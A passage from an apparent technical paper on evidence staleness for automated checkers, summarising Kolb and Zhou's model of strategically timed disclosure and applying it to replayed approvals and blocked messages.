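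The half-life schedule rechecked each type of fact at an interval taken from earlier publications. It worked well while those intervals roughly matched how fast the facts changed, but became the worst of the four methods once the facts changed faster. ERRAND lost only two to three points by not knowing the true rate, probably because each observation corrects a belief regardless of the assumed rate. Its published algorithm has no step for learning the rates, so the test shows that it tolerates wrong estimates but not that it can improve them. A gate that enforces a fixed window gets no such corrections unless someone compares expired evidence with the facts.

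### A sender who chooses when to show evidence

ERRAND's agent looks for evidence itself, but evidence often comes from someone who has an interest in the outcome and can choose when to show it. Kolb and Zhou model this situation using a changing fact that is either good or bad for the sender. At a random time, the sender privately receives one genuine report of the fact's current state. The sender can show the report immediately, later or never, but can't alter it. The sender wants the receiver to believe at every moment that the state is good, and cares less about later moments than earlier ones. The receiver knows the rates and the sender's motives, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

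Suppose a broker hopes to sell the spare part and will at some point receive one warehouse count. Kolb and Zhou show that if the report includes the time of the count, there is only one equilibrium, a pattern in which neither side could do better by acting or reasoning differently. In this equilibrium, the broker shows good news immediately. Holding a good report from 10:00 until 15:00 would gain the broker nothing, because the buyer's belief at 15:00 would be 0.65 whether the report was shown then or at 10:00, and the buyer would be more doubtful in the meantime.

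Bad news comes out too, but later. If a count found no parts, the chance that they are back *t* hours later is

*p*∗(1 − exp(−(*a* + *b*)*t*)),

which is 0.18 after five hours and climbs towards 1/3. The broker waits until this chance equals what the buyer believes after hearing nothing. By then the report does no harm, and showing it has an advantage. The buyer knows that the broker gets only one report, so once it is out, further silence can't suggest that the broker is hiding bad news.

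In equilibrium, a buyer can also draw conclusions from the broker's silence. With the rates of the stock example, an initial belief of 1/3 and a report that arrives after 20 hours on average, Kolb and Zhou's equations give a delay of 12.6 hours for bad news. A buyer who has heard nothing for longer than that can rule out a good report and an old bad one. The broker then has a 63% chance of having no report yet and a 37% chance of hiding a bad one less than 12.6 hours old. Weighing these two possibilities lowers the buyer's belief from 0.33 to 0.28, an inference that Alqithami's router does not make.

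Without the time of the count, the broker can make old good news look new. If buyers expected good news immediately, they would treat any good report as fresh, and a short delay would make their belief higher at every later moment. Let *r* be the rate at which the broker discounts the future. For a very short delay ε, the broker loses (1 − *p*₀)ε while the buyer still holds the initial belief *p*₀, and gains *a*ε/(*a* + *b* + *r*) afterwards. Delay therefore pays if

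*p*₀ > (*b* + *r*)/(*a* + *b* + *r*).

With *r* = 0.1 per hour, the threshold is 0.6. A broker whose buyer's belief is already 0.9 loses 0.1ε and gains 0.4ε, so good reports accumulate without the buyer seeing them.

The broker can't plan to release them all at one known moment either. A buyer would suspect that a report shown at that moment was old, so the broker could wait an instant longer to make it look new. If a fact never recovers once it has failed, Kolb and Zhou construct an equilibrium in which a sender facing a very confident receiver first withholds good news, then releases it at random times, and finally shows it as soon as it arrives. Other equilibria exist, but all involve some delay whenever the initial belief is above the threshold. Bad news can take longer still, because the sender can no longer prove that it is old. A very impatient sender may hold it back for any length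 of time, or release it only at regular intervals.

In the cases Kolb and Zhou compare, time stamps help the receiver by showing the age of a report and by getting some reports disclosed sooner. They don't change the sender's average payoff, because a receiver with correct expectations is right on average, so no disclosure schedule can raise its average belief above the true probability. Individual senders can still gain or lose. For a fact that can't recover, time stamps on average help senders who receive good news and hurt those who receive bad news.

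Unlike a replay-only adversary, this sender can receive new evidence after the interaction begins. The result about time stamps still applies in part to replay, because a buyer can trust a copy with an authenticated observation time only as much as its age allows. The inference from silence is harder to apply. If an attacker is blocking the broker's messages, a buyer who reads the silence as hidden bad news will be wrong, and the attacker can lower the buyer's belief without sending anything.

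Kolb and Zhou's sender also can't see how the fact changes after the report. The attacker in the budget-file example might know that the owner has withdrawn permission, and can present the old approval at exactly that moment. They note that if a sender could watch the fact, a receiver might take an unexpected good report as a sign that the state had turned bad. For a checker, this means that the 0.8 at the end of the 2.4-hour window applies only if the time of presentation has nothing to do with the fact. Someone who watches the fact needs it to fail only once before the evidence expires, and the chance of that is

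1 − exp(−*a*Δ),

or 21% with the invented rates. About one token in five would give this attacker an opening, and the claim would be false every time the attacker used one.
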